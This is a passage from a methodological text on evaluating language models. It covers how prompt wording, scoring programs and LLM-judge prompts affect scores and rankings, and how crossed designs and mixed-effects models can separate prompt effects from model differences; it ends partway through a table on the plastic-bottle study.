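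Mizrahi and colleagues still concluded that checking the templates by hand may be unnecessary. They ranked the models with and without the invalid templates, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings was at least 0.948 on average, whether they ranked by average score, best score or a combination. They left out one LMENTRY task whose rankings changed, apparently because of an error in the benchmark's scoring script.

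In a contrasting case, Messing tested three models on MMLU with five wordings, one of which omitted the instruction to answer with a letter. Many answers to that wording were cut off. With the other four, accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 per cent, and prompt-related components made up 2.7 per cent of the variance of the estimated average score. Including the faulty wording and scoring its cut-off answers as wrong would raise that share to 70 per cent. If the other components stayed the same, the prompt-related variance would be about 84 times as large.

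The two results are compatible. Mizrahi and colleagues' rankings rest on many wordings per task, so no single template affects them much, and one that lowers every model's score equally doesn't change the order. Messing's faulty template was one of only five, and his measure counts any difference in difficulty between wordings, whether or not it changes a ranking. Unchecked paraphrases may be good enough for ranking models by their average over a hundred wordings, but a team that has only five, or that wants to know how much wording matters, needs to check each one.

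Checkers should read the exact text that the model will receive, with an item inserted. Pecher and colleagues checked their generated prompts by hand, but one of their ten AG News instructions, as printed in the appendix, labels the news item "Topic:" while the other nine label it "Sentence:". Trying the prompt on a few items outside the test set will also reveal cut-off or unreadable answers, as it would have with the faulty MMLU wording.

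The team should then finalise the set of wordings before seeing any scores, because a low score does not show that a wording is invalid. In Mizrahi and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5 scored 4 per cent when asked which of two words was longer, and 70 per cent when the words were in quotation marks. Both versions are valid, but anyone who saw the scores first would be tempted to drop the lower-scoring one. Baumann and colleagues, cited by Messing, found that researchers who use language models to label text could reverse 68 per cent of statistically significant effects by deliberately selecting models and prompts. If the team later finds a fault in a wording, the report should give the result with and without that wording.

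### The same wordings for every model, or each model's best

Testing all models on the same wordings measures how well they do when nobody has adapted the prompt to them, while using each model's best wording measures what it can do after tuning. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the average over common wordings for developers reporting on a new model, and the maximum for teams building one application. On LMENTRY's rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for the highest maximum score, 74 per cent, but averaged only 17 and 15 per cent respectively.

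The choice of prompt can also change which model scores higher on creative work. Across the ten prompts in the plastic-bottle study, GPT 5.1 averaged 3.81 for originality and Grok 4.1 averaged 3.72, but Grok scored higher on the persona prompt, which was the best prompt for both. The persona prompt was best for five of the twelve models, a prompt to think across different fields for another five, and a warning against generic ideas for the remaining two. These prompts give different instructions, so scores would probably vary less across rewordings of a single request.

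*Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) recommends tuning prompts before comparing models for an application, because tuning changed the rankings in its tests. However, it used only two tuning methods, did not repeat the tuning to measure how much the results vary, and did not try one model's tuned prompts on another. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) also found that rankings changed, on five of seven benchmarks, when it used the best-performing prompts instead of the standard ones. Those prompts raised accuracy by 6 per cent on average. OpenAI's o3 Mini stayed first overall, but by a smaller margin.

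Tuning the prompt also helps some recent models more than others. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored below GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2 on chess puzzles before tuning and above both afterward. None of the six tuning methods was best for every model. A model's best prompt is therefore only the best that a particular method found, and a different method might change which model scores highest.

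Picking the highest-scoring wording also exaggerates performance, because its score is partly due to chance. Suppose ten wordings are equally good and each measured accuracy has a standard error of five points. If the errors are independent, the highest score will overstate the true accuracy by almost eight points on average. The exaggeration is smaller when all the wordings are tested on the same items. A team can avoid it by choosing each model's wording on one set of items and reporting the model's score on another.

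Every model must also get the same amount of tuning. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) shows why this matters for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and similar uses. The main leaderboard for these models lets contributors choose their own prompts. In a simulation that gave one model its best prompt and left the others on their defaults, the ranking changed noticeably. A team can create the same imbalance, even unintentionally, by refining prompts on its own model and then running its competitors' models on a standard template.

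## Scoring the text without adding or hiding prompt effects

Scoring can distort a comparison even when the prompt wordings are well matched. Suppose one template leads model A to put its answers in bold, and the scoring program doesn't recognise bold answers. A's score falls although its answers are as good as before, and the team reports a prompt effect that the program created. A scorer can also hide real differences between templates or between models, for example by giving nearly every text 4 out of 5.

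When answers are right or wrong, a program can extract each one and compare it with the correct answer. For summaries, stories and other open-ended text, many researchers use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare texts. A judge avoids many of the errors such a program makes, but it also needs a prompt, and rewording that prompt can change the scores.

### When a program misreads the answers

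A scoring program first looks for the answer in an expected place, such as after the words "Final answer:", and then checks whether it matches the correct one. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured how often each step fails for 36 open-weight models on 15 tasks. They identified failures by comparison with the verdicts of a large language model, which agreed with human raters 97.5 per cent of the time in a check against 3,212 annotations.

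The errors differed greatly between models. On multiple-choice questions, the program underestimated Qwen-3 32B's accuracy by 23.8 points, which lowered the model about 18 places in the ranking. Almost all of the loss came from the second step, where the program failed to match an answer it had found. On open-ended math problems, Llama-3 70B lost 30.4 points, 29 of them because the program found no answer. Gemma-3 4B's multiple-choice accuracy was almost unaffected, so it rose six places as other models fell. The program gave some models an advantage even though all of them received the same format instruction.

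*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a multilingual model, reports a smaller reversal that human raters confirmed. On MMLU, Gemma-3-27B scored one point higher than Qwen-3-32B when a pattern-matching program did the scoring, but four points lower with an LLM judge and five points lower with human raters. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, one model scored 0.3 per cent when the program required an exact match and 80.0 per cent when only the beginning had to match.

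### Replacing the program with an LLM judge

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies came from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the rigid method took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. As an alternative, they gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and asked whether the response matched the correct answer.

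They then ranked the models under each template and averaged the Spearman correlation over all pairs of templates. The table compares the two methods on the same four open-weight models.

| Benchmark | Option probabilities | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (very hard science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |

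With four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so an average of 0.92 means that most pairs of templates gave the same order. The average of 0.50 on GPQA Diamond is lower than the 0.6 that results from swapping both the top two and the bottom two models, so that ranking stayed unstable when the judge did the scoring.

Adding the three commercial models raises the GPQA figure to 0.90. This increase is only limited reassurance, because those models are probably well ahead of the other four, as they were on ARC-Challenge, and almost any template can separate strong models from weak ones.

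A careful scoring program can do as well as a judge. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the program simplified each expression and checked whether it was mathematically equivalent to the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.96 with either method. On NarrativeQA, where models answer questions about stories, the program counted shared words, so "Fifty years" got only half credit when the correct answer was "50 years". Using the judge instead raised the correlation from 0.59 to 0.87.

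Part of the improvement on multiple-choice questions probably comes from differences between the templates. Some label the options with letters and others with numbers. One asks for the sentence "I have chosen option [choice]", while another ends with "Response:". Several templates change the answer format, and keeping it fixed would give a rigid scorer fewer chances to fail.

Human raters also checked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark, under all twelve templates. On ARC-Challenge, 86 per cent of Gemma-2's answers were consistently right or consistently wrong across the templates, but on GPQA Diamond only 52 per cent were. The models always chose the most probable next piece of text, so random sampling does not explain the changes. Hua and colleagues have good evidence that rigid scoring exaggerates prompt sensitivity, but their data also show that some of the sensitivity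 is real.

Because the raters saw only one model per benchmark, the check is also weak evidence on whether the judge treats different models equally. Hua and colleagues tried GPT-4o-mini as a second judge on ARC-Challenge, and it gave nearly the same average scores and model rankings. The one notable difference was for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was both the original judge and one of the models being tested. Its apparent prompt sensitivity, measured as the standard deviation of its accuracy across templates, was four times as high when it judged itself (0.020) as when GPT-4o-mini judged it (0.005).

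A tolerant judge can also hide failures that matter. If a company's software accepts only a single letter, it can't use a correct answer given inside a paragraph, but a judge told to ignore explanations will still mark that answer correct. The team should decide in advance whether following the format is part of the claim and, if it is, score format separately.

### Rewording the judge's prompt

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* varies the wording of the judge's own prompt. The researchers took judge prompts from published work and had a language model write four paraphrases of each. Five judge models then scored the same texts with all five versions of each prompt, on 12 datasets covering dialogue, question answering and summaries.

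The main measure is Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$\bar{P}$ is the share of pairs of judge prompts that gave a text the same score, averaged over all texts. $P_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each score occurs overall. Kappa is 1 when all the prompts always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

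When the researchers ran the same judge prompt five times, kappa was 0.89. With the reworded prompts it averaged 0.40 in the paper's main table, although the text also gives 0.24. Ten human annotators using the same paraphrased instructions reached 0.80. The paper says the human figures were normalised to a scale from 0 to 1, so they may not be directly comparable with the judges'.

Some of the paraphrases also changed the task. One original prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria for rating a response from 1 to 10. One paraphrase lists coherence and informativeness instead, and another lists clarity and usefulness. A judge that follows these instructions should sometimes score the same response differently. Kappa was 0.28 for this group of prompts.

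However, different criteria cannot explain all the disagreement, because kappa was only 0.31 among a group of prompts that ask, in very similar terms, whether a response is understandable.

If a judge prompt lowers every score by one point, kappa falls but the models keep the same ranking, as they do when a template is harder for every model. The researchers therefore also ranked four models under each of the five judge prompts, using 100 texts per task and averaging over three samples.

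| Texts and what the judge rated | Average Kendall's tau | Changes of leading model |
|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog, overall quality | 1.00 | 0 of 4 |
| Topical-Chat, dialogue quality | 0.83 | 1 of 4 |
| Persona-based dialogue, overall quality | 0.80 | 2 of 4 |
| SummEval, summary quality | 0.64 | 2 of 4 |
| SQuAD v2, correctness of answers | 0.18 | 3 of 4 |

The ranking on DailyDialog never changed, even though its prompts named different criteria. The ranking on SQuAD v2 correctness was the least stable, yet this was one of only two tasks where kappa, which measures agreement about individual scores, reached 0.61, a common minimum for annotation studies. This is probably because all four models answer such questions about equally well, so a few changed scores can reorder them. Kappa is therefore a poor guide to whether a ranking will hold, and a team has to check the gap between its models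 under each judge prompt.

### Separating the effect of wording from random variation

The kappa of 0.89 for a repeated prompt was measured at a temperature close to zero. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's output. At a temperature of 0.7, kappa for the same repeated prompt fell to 0.39, about as low as the average for reworded prompts. If a study rewords the judge prompt at an ordinary temperature and finds disagreement, that is therefore weak evidence that the rewording caused it, unless the study also repeats the original prompt.

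Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, built this control into their design. They gave 25 judges 880 items from four tasks. Each judge assessed an item under one wording, again under the same wording, and then under another. The cost of rewording is the drop from the first kind of agreement to the second:

$$\Delta = \text{agreement across wordings} - \text{agreement on repeating one wording}$$

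Among judges whose repeated verdicts agreed at least 90 per cent of the time, rewording the prompt lowered agreement by an average of 18.1 percentage points when they rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. The average drop was 5.7 points when they judged whether a statement was true, 4.5 when they chose the better of two responses, and 3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. Several judges came from the same company, and after allowing for that, only the drops for coherence and truth were clearly above the two-point threshold the researchers had set for a meaningful effect.

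A five-point scale allows more ways to disagree than a choice between two options, but coherence still showed the largest loss when the researchers reduced its scale to two values. Asking which of two texts is better therefore seems safer than asking for a rating, where the research question allows it. The judge should see each pair in both orders, since judges tend to favour the text that comes first.

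A judge model can give consistent ratings when a prompt is repeated and still depend heavily on the prompt's wording. Llama 3 8B gave the same coherence rating every time the prompt was repeated, but changed a third of its ratings when the prompt was reworded. Rewording also affected newer judges, with Gemini 3.7 Flash losing 6 points and Claude Opus 4.7 losing 18. No independent rater checked that the paired instructions were equivalent, so part of these losses may come from small differences in meaning.

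With few repeats, random variation can also make a judge look sensitive to wording when it isn't. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, derive the size of the error. Their measure of prompt sensitivity is the average squared distance between the distribution of verdicts under each wording and the distribution over all wordings. If a team tests *K* wordings in both orders of the two candidates, with *R* calls each, the simple estimate is too high by an average of

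$$\frac{K-1}{2KR}\,U_{\text{call}}$$

where $U_{\text{call}}$ is the probability that two calls with an identical prompt disagree. More repeats shrink the error, while more wordings do not. As a check, the researchers labelled identical prompts as if they were different wordings. With two calls each, the simple estimate for a Qwen judge was 0.041 although the true value was zero. The corrected estimate was −0.005.

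The correction can reverse a conclusion about which judge is steadier. In a test with six wordings and four calls each, a Qwen judge looked more sensitive to wording than a Gemma judge (0.025 versus 0.019). After the correction, the Qwen judge looked less sensitive (0.005 versus 0.018).

Setting the temperature to zero makes a judge more repeatable, but it can make the wording matter more. A judge might lean slightly towards text A under one wording and slightly towards text B under another. At a temperature of 1, it gives mixed verdicts under both. At zero, it always picks A under the first wording and B under the second. Feng and colleagues observed this pattern in Qwen3.6-27B when they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0. Disagreement between identical calls fell from 35 per cent to under 1 per cent, while the corrected measure of prompt sensitivity rose from 0.011 to 0.054. At zero temperature,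 a team learns little by repeating a judge prompt and would do better to use those calls to test other wordings.

### How both findings can be true

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua and colleagues report that LLM judges make rankings more stable, while *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that rankings change with the judge's prompt. Hua and colleagues reworded the instruction to the models and kept the judge prompt fixed for each benchmark. The other study reworded the instruction to the judge and kept the texts being judged fixed.

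The earlier equation for the gap between two models can include both. Let *p* be the wording given to the models and *j* the judge prompt. Leaving out a term for the combination of all three, the gap is

$$Y_{Apj} - Y_{Bpj} = (\alpha_A - \alpha_B) + \left[(\alpha\beta)_{Ap} - (\alpha\beta)_{Bp}\right] + \left[(\alpha\gamma)_{Aj} - (\alpha\gamma)_{Bj}\right]$$

where (αγ) is the part of a score that depends on the pairing of model and judge prompt. If one judge prompt rewards detail and model A writes long answers, the last bracket favours A. A study with a fixed judge prompt adds the same advantage under every wording *p*. A's lead may then hold under all twelve templates and still disappear when someone rewords the judge prompt.

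The two studies also gave their judges different tasks. Hua and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no decision on whether a response matched a known answer, which leaves little room for interpretation. Many judges in the other study had no reference answer and had to decide whether a reply was interesting or how good it was overall. Kappa averaged 0.69 when the judge checked a response against supplied evidence and 0.26 when it rated the general quality of a dialogue.

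But a reference answer does not guarantee a stable ranking. The judges of SQuAD v2 answers had one, and their ranking was the least stable of all. They used a scale from 1 to 5, so they could disagree about how much to deduct for a missing detail. Hua and colleagues did not reword their judge prompts, so their results don't show how stable their rankings would have been if they had.

### A good prompt for one judge may not suit another

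*PrExMe!* (Leiter and Eger, 2024) is an early large study of judge prompts. It combined task descriptions, output formats and reasoning instructions into more than 720 templates, tested them on seven open-weight models in more than 6.6 million evaluations, and compared the scores with human ratings of translations and summaries.

Different models worked best with different formats. Among the most successful prompts for Llama 3 70B, 90 per cent asked for a verbal label such as "catastrophic" or "marvelous". For OpenOrca-Platypus2-13B, only 8 per cent did, and the rest asked for a number. Changing the scale from "0 to 100" to "−1 to +1" could strongly affect which model agreed best with the human ratings, while changing it to "−100 to 100" made little difference. These models are now old, but using a single output format can still make one judge look better than another.

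*Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* (Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in much newer models. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 153 undergraduate psychology essays from three British universities. Each model used 27 prompts, which combined three levels of detail in the marking criteria, three amounts of information about the usual spread of marks, and three methods of reaching a mark.

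The researchers measured how far each model's marks typically were from the human marks, then asked which feature of the prompt explained the differences in accuracy between the 27 prompts. For Gemini, the marking criteria accounted for 57 per cent of the variance. For GPT, the method of reaching a mark accounted for 35 per cent. For Claude, the method accounted for 32 per cent and the information about marks for 24 per cent. With only 27 prompts per model, these shares are imprecise, and the interval around Gemini's 57 per cent runs from 29 to 78 per cent.

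At one university, the best combination of model and prompt had a typical error of 5.8 marks and the worst had 10.9. Giving every essay the average mark would have given an error of 7.0. Corsi and colleagues chose the best and worst combinations using the same essays they used to measure the errors, which exaggerates the gap. The gap also includes the difference between the models, because the best result came from Gemini and the worst from Claude.

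These prompts are different conditions rather than rewordings. Still, the results show that a team that replaces its judge cannot assume the old judge prompt will still work well, and has to compare the new judge's scores with human ratings again.

### Combining several judge prompts

One remedy is to score each text under several judge prompts and combine the results. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* compares ways of combining them by measuring how well the combined scores correlate with human scores on three datasets. Averaging the scores from five prompts gave correlations of 0.54 or 0.55. Keeping only scores on which at least three prompts agreed gave correlations of 0.55 to 0.63.

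Plain averaging is a safer default than the second method, which looks better partly because it leaves out the texts on which the prompts disagree. When the researchers used the average for those texts instead of dropping them, the second method's correlation fell below that of plain averaging on two of the three datasets. A study that compares models also has reason to keep those texts, since one model may have written more of them than another.

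Using five prompts requires five times as many calls as using one, so the researchers also tried *selective aggregation*. A small classifier takes the text and the first judge prompt and predicts whether the first score will match the majority of the five. If it predicts a match, the first score stands. Otherwise, they run the other prompts until there is a majority or all five have run. The paper reports that this method used an average of 1.99 calls instead of 5 and recovered 86 per cent of the decisions.

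The saving is probably smaller for graded scores. The calculation assumes that 69 per cent of all texts need only one call, but 69 per cent is the classifier's success rate on texts whose first score does match the majority. On graded scales, that was true of only 44 per cent of texts. The classifier also wrongly skips about 15 per cent of the rest, so roughly 39 per cent of texts would stop after one call. The paper puts the average for the others at about 4.25, which gives

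$$0.39 \times 1 + 0.61 \times 4.25 \approx 3.0$$

calls per text. For yes-or-no questions, the first answer matched the majority 95 per cent of the time, so there is little need for more prompts at all.

The paper also lacks a comparison with repeated use of one prompt. Averaging several calls reduces random variation even when the wording stays the same, and the researchers acknowledge that this may explain some of their gains. A fair test would compare five wordings used once each with one wording used five times, at a temperature where repeated calls can give different outputs.

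### Checking the scorer

A team should save every generated text before scoring it, so that it can apply a second scorer to the same texts. If a gap in scores between two templates disappears under the second scorer, the first scorer probably caused it. If the gap remains under several sound scorers, the templates probably changed what the models wrote.

The next step is to read the outputs without a usable score and count them separately for each model and wording. For a scoring program, these are texts in which it found no answer. For an LLM judge, *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) lists verbal grades instead of numbers, numbers outside the scale, ranges such as "7–8", and output that stops before the score. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), one judge returned empty responses for more than 80 per cent of Dutch texts when the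 prompt asked it to reason first.

How a team handles these failures can change the result. Leiter and Eger found no score in 13 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the stage of their study, and filled each gap with the average score for that template. This keeps the template's average the same but makes good and bad texts look more alike. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) left unreadable responses out of its accuracy figures. Only 1.3 per cent were unreadable, so the overall effect was small. But the paper attributes them to the models, and leaving them out overstates the accuracy of any model that produces many.

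A better rule depends on what caused the failure. If the text contains a clear answer that the program missed, the team should correct the program and rescore every model. If the model gave no answer or several contradictory ones, the text counts as a failure. If the judge failed, the team should rerun the judge, because the model under test didn't cause the failure. The team should also count the judge's refusals separately. In JudgeSense, one Claude Sonnet judge refused about a quarter of the relevance questions, and leaving those out could change which texts the comparison covers.

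Some wrong scores look normal and don't show up among the failures, so someone also has to check a sample of the successfully scored texts by hand. The sample should include every model and every wording, and the checker should not know which model or wording produced each text. The math study checked 500 responses across tasks and model families and found that the program had extracted a wrong answer in 0.9 per cent. If a checker finds no errors in 100 texts, the true error rate could still be about 3 per cent. That rate could erase a one-point lead if the errors all fell on one model, but not a ten-point lead.

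Finally, the team should vary the judge and the judge prompt while keeping the texts fixed. For example, two models, three wordings and 50 items give 300 texts. Two judges with three judge prompts each, run twice, can score them in 3,600 calls without generating new texts. The team then calculates A's lead over B for each of the six combinations of judge and judge prompt. The repeated runs show how much of the variation is random, which also helps the team budget for the full study.

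The team has to score the texts from every generation wording with every judge prompt. If it scores the first wording's texts with one judge prompt and the second's with another, it cannot tell whether the wording or the judge prompt changed the scores. If model A leads under some judge prompts and trails under others, averaging the scores may produce a winner, but the result depends on which judge prompts the team happened to write. The best way to find out which model did better is then to have people rate the texts on which the judge prompts disagree.

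## Crossing models with prompt wordings and reading the result

Once a team has settled on its wordings and scorer, it should use a crossed design, in which every model answers the same items under every wording. If model A ran only on two easy wordings and model B only on two hard ones, the team couldn't tell whether a gap between their scores came from the models or the prompts.

### Choosing the models

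A company choosing between two products needs to test only those two. Milička notes that research on language models has mostly tested existential claims, such as "there is a model that can do this", which need only one positive case. The claim that personas make language models more original also covers models that nobody tested, so the tested models have to represent the rest.

Such a claim needs at least six models to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold, even if all of them agree. If a persona were equally likely to raise or lower the score in each model, the scores of five independent models would all change in the same direction 1 time in 16 (about 6 per cent), and those of six would do so 1 time in 32 (about 3 per cent).

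Real models are not independent, however. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, each question had three wrong options. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between accurate models from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them. Some of this agreement probably arises because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

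A standard formula converts the average correlation ρ between *n* models into the number of independent models that would provide the same amount of evidence:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.2, ten models count as about 3.6 independent ones, and adding more models cannot raise this above 1/ρ, which is 5. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar 3.5 for ten open-weight LLM judges. *Hidden Clones* (2026) used a different method and reports fewer than three for 17 models that answer questions about images.

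The evidence is mixed on whether models from different families are more independent than models from the same family. In *Hidden Clones*, the correlation between two models' accuracy on individual questions averaged 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested rough numerical estimates, could not distinguish the correlations within families from those between families. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma judge and a Qwen judge made more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes. Choosing models from several families is sensible, but it does not guarantee independence.

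These studies measure whether models make the same errors, but a comparison between conditions holds across models only if the conditions affect those models similarly. Two models can fail the same questions and still respond differently to a persona prompt. In the plastic-bottle study by Haase and colleagues, the persona prompt raised originality by 0.63 points in GPT 5.1 but by 0.28 in GPT 5.2, although both models come from OpenAI.

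A simple check is to average the effect within each developer before comparing developers. Across the twelve models in that study, the persona gains an average of 0.40 points over the direct request (95 per cent interval 0.24 to 0.56). Averaging within developers leaves eight values, with a mean of 0.41 and a wider interval of 0.18 to 0.65. The gain is still clearly positive, though this result applies only to that one persona text.

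Results may also agree across models because every model was given the same flawed test. In GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in school math problems and found that scores fell consistently across 25 models. They took this as a sign that the models lack genuine reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) found that the new problems contained larger numbers on average, which could make the arithmetic harder for every model. Testing more models on the same problems would not reveal this.

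Długosz and colleagues also retested 20 of the models. Under the original prompt format, only eight showed a statistically significant change in accuracy, and in five of those eight, the change was not significant under any of the four alternative formats. But the team tried the alternative formats only on those eight models, so some were likely to lose significance by chance. Two of the formats also asked for Python code, which changes the task. Both problems weaken the evidence that the drop depends on the format. Analysing all the models and formats together would test this more directly.

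A reasonable minimum for a general claim about models is one model from each of six developers. More developers are better, because models from different developers are still not fully independent. Additional models from the same developer are mainly useful for other questions, such as whether an effect depends on model size.

### A worked example with three models and four wordings

In this invented example, three models summarise the same documents under four prompt wordings, P1 to P4. Each entry is an average over many items and runs, with a standard error of about one point.

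| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72 | 70 | 60 | 66 | 67 |
| Model B | 66 | 67 | 64 | 67 | 66 |
| Model C | 60 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |
| Mean | 66 | 66 | 61 | 63 | 64 |

P3 is the hardest wording, with a mean score of 61 against a grand mean of 64. If it were equally hard for every model, A, whose mean is 67, would score 67 + 61 − 64 = 64 under it. A scores 60, so the interaction for A and P3 is −4, which means P3 lowers A's score by four points more than its general difficulty explains. The same calculation gives +1 for B and +3 for C.

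To compare two models, the team subtracts their scores under each wording and calculates an interval for the average difference:

$$\bar{d} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average difference, *s* the standard deviation of the differences and *k* the number of wordings. With four wordings, *t* is 3.18 for a 95 per cent interval. For A minus B, *s* is 4.4, so the interval extends 7.0 points on either side of the average.

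| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 6 | 3 | −4 | −1 | 1 | −6.0 to 8.0 |
| B minus C | 6 | 6 | 5 | 11 | 7 | 2.7 to 11.3 |
| A minus C | 12 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 0.3 to 15.7 |

A team that used only P1 would report that A beats B, and the result would look secure because the six-point lead is more than four times its standard error of 1.4. The four wordings together do not support that conclusion, because B leads under two of them and the interval includes zero. Adding more documents would hardly narrow the interval, since most of its width comes from differences between wordings. The results also do not show that A and B are equally good, because either model could still lead by several points on average.

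C ranks last under all four wordings, and both intervals for C exclude zero. The weakest evidence for this ranking is A's one-point lead over C under P3, which could easily be noise.

Kendall's *W*, which measures agreement between rankings, is 0.75 for this grid. All of that agreement comes from C, which is always last, while A and B each come first twice. *W* can therefore be fairly high even when it is unclear which model is best, so a team should also report the differences between pairs of models.

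Leaving out one wording at a time is a quick check on such a small grid. Without P3, A leads B by 2.7 points on average, but without P1, A trails B by 0.7 points. B's lead over C stays between 5.7 and 7.7 points whichever wording is left out.

The intervals also assume that the wordings provide independent evidence. If P2 were P1 with one synonym changed, the grid would contain little more than three distinct wordings, and the intervals would be too narrow. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) uses the term "pseudoreplication" for the error of treating related observations as independent. Lin recommends reporting how many separate groups the data contain, and using corrected methods or sensitivity checks when there are few.

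### The mixed model

The grid contains only averages. A mixed model uses every individual score and estimates how much of the variation comes from each source. For one task item, it adds a term for each run *r* to the earlier equation for average scores:

$$Y_{mpr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + (\alpha\beta)_{mp} + \epsilon_{mpr}$$

In the worked example, the overall mean μ is 64. The model effects $\alpha_m$ are +3 for A, +2 for B and −5 for C, and the prompt effects $\beta_p$ are +2 for P1 and P2, −3 for P3 and −1 for P4. The interaction $(\alpha\beta)_{mp}$ is −4 for A under P3. The new term, $\epsilon_{mpr}$, is run noise, which is the difference between one run's score and the average for that model and prompt.

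A mixed model can combine fixed and random effects. It estimates a separate value for each language model or prompt in the study when the effect is fixed, and how much those values vary when the effect is random.

We can estimate the variance of the interaction by hand. The squares of the twelve interactions add up to 50. Dividing by (3 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 6 gives 8.3, and subtracting 1 for the squared standard error of each entry leaves a variance of about 7.3, or a standard deviation of 2.7 points. The gap between two models would typically vary by about 3.8 points from one wording to another, so a six-point lead under a single wording is not strong evidence that the model would lead under others.

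With only one run per model and prompt pair, the calculation could not separate the interaction from run noise. If the study has many items, the mixed model also needs terms for the items and for their interactions with models and prompts. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* (2025) is a tutorial on adding such a second random variable, for psychologists who want to generalise beyond the materials they tested.

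### What fixed and random effects allow a team to claim

| Random effects | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Neither | A averaged higher than B under these four wordings |
| Prompts | A does this task better than B under wordings of this kind |
| Models | This persona text makes models of this kind more original |
| Prompts and models | Personas make models of this kind more original, however someone words them |

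In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing treats prompts as random and models as fixed, because researchers usually choose models on purpose and do not want to generalise to a population of them. This suits a comparison of named models but not a claim about personas in general, for which the models are also a sample.

Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, measured the error that results when researchers treat their stimuli as fixed but generalise beyond them. In most of the brain-imaging datasets they reanalysed, the standard method inflated the test statistics by 50 to 200 per cent. In their simulations, the inflation was worst with many participants and few stimuli. The equivalent in language model research is a study with thousands of runs but only one or two prompt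 templates.

*New Report* (2026), from NIST, the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the larger set of similar questions. The second has a wider interval, so two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second.

To generalise a condition's effect to other models, an analysis should let the size of that effect vary from model to model, using a random slope as well as a random intercept. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) refitted its analysis with only a random intercept for each of its six models. This allows some models to make more errors than others overall, but treats the effect of changing the memory condition as the same in each. With six models, adding a random slope would give only a rough estimate of how much the effect varies.

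Prompt wording can affect models differently even when its average effect is small, so a small average does not show that results are independent of the prompt. Messing had three LLM judges rate the safety of 141 responses under several judge prompts. The average effect of wording accounted for less than 0.5 per cent of the variance, but the interaction between judge and prompt accounted for 12.4 per cent. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) rightly bases its claim about prompts on such interactions as well as the average effect, but it used only three kinds of prompt, which is a small sample for estimating how much prompts vary.

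Interactions can also make a leaderboard's rankings less reliable. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests AI agents on command-line tasks, using a harness that supplies each model's instructions and tools. Messing treated the harness as part of the prompt and reanalysed 22,198 trials of 17 models under six harnesses. The interaction between model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The leaderboard's own intervals reflect only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, and they do not overlap for 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. When Messing accounted for variation between tasks and harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equal, and models far apart on the leaderboard may still differ clearly.

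### The plastic-bottle study

Haase and colleagues applied this mixed model to answers from their twelve language models and ten prompts, running each language model on its provider's default settings. They could not score 130 of the 12,000 answers for originality. They also counted the ideas in each answer, a measure psychologists call fluency.

The table shows the percentage of variance from each source. The middle column comes from applying the same model to the published averages and standard deviations for four plain requests: the direct request and three variants of it, one with synonyms, one with a new order and one with typing errors.

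| Source | Originality, all ten prompts | Originality, four plain requests | Fluency, all ten prompts |
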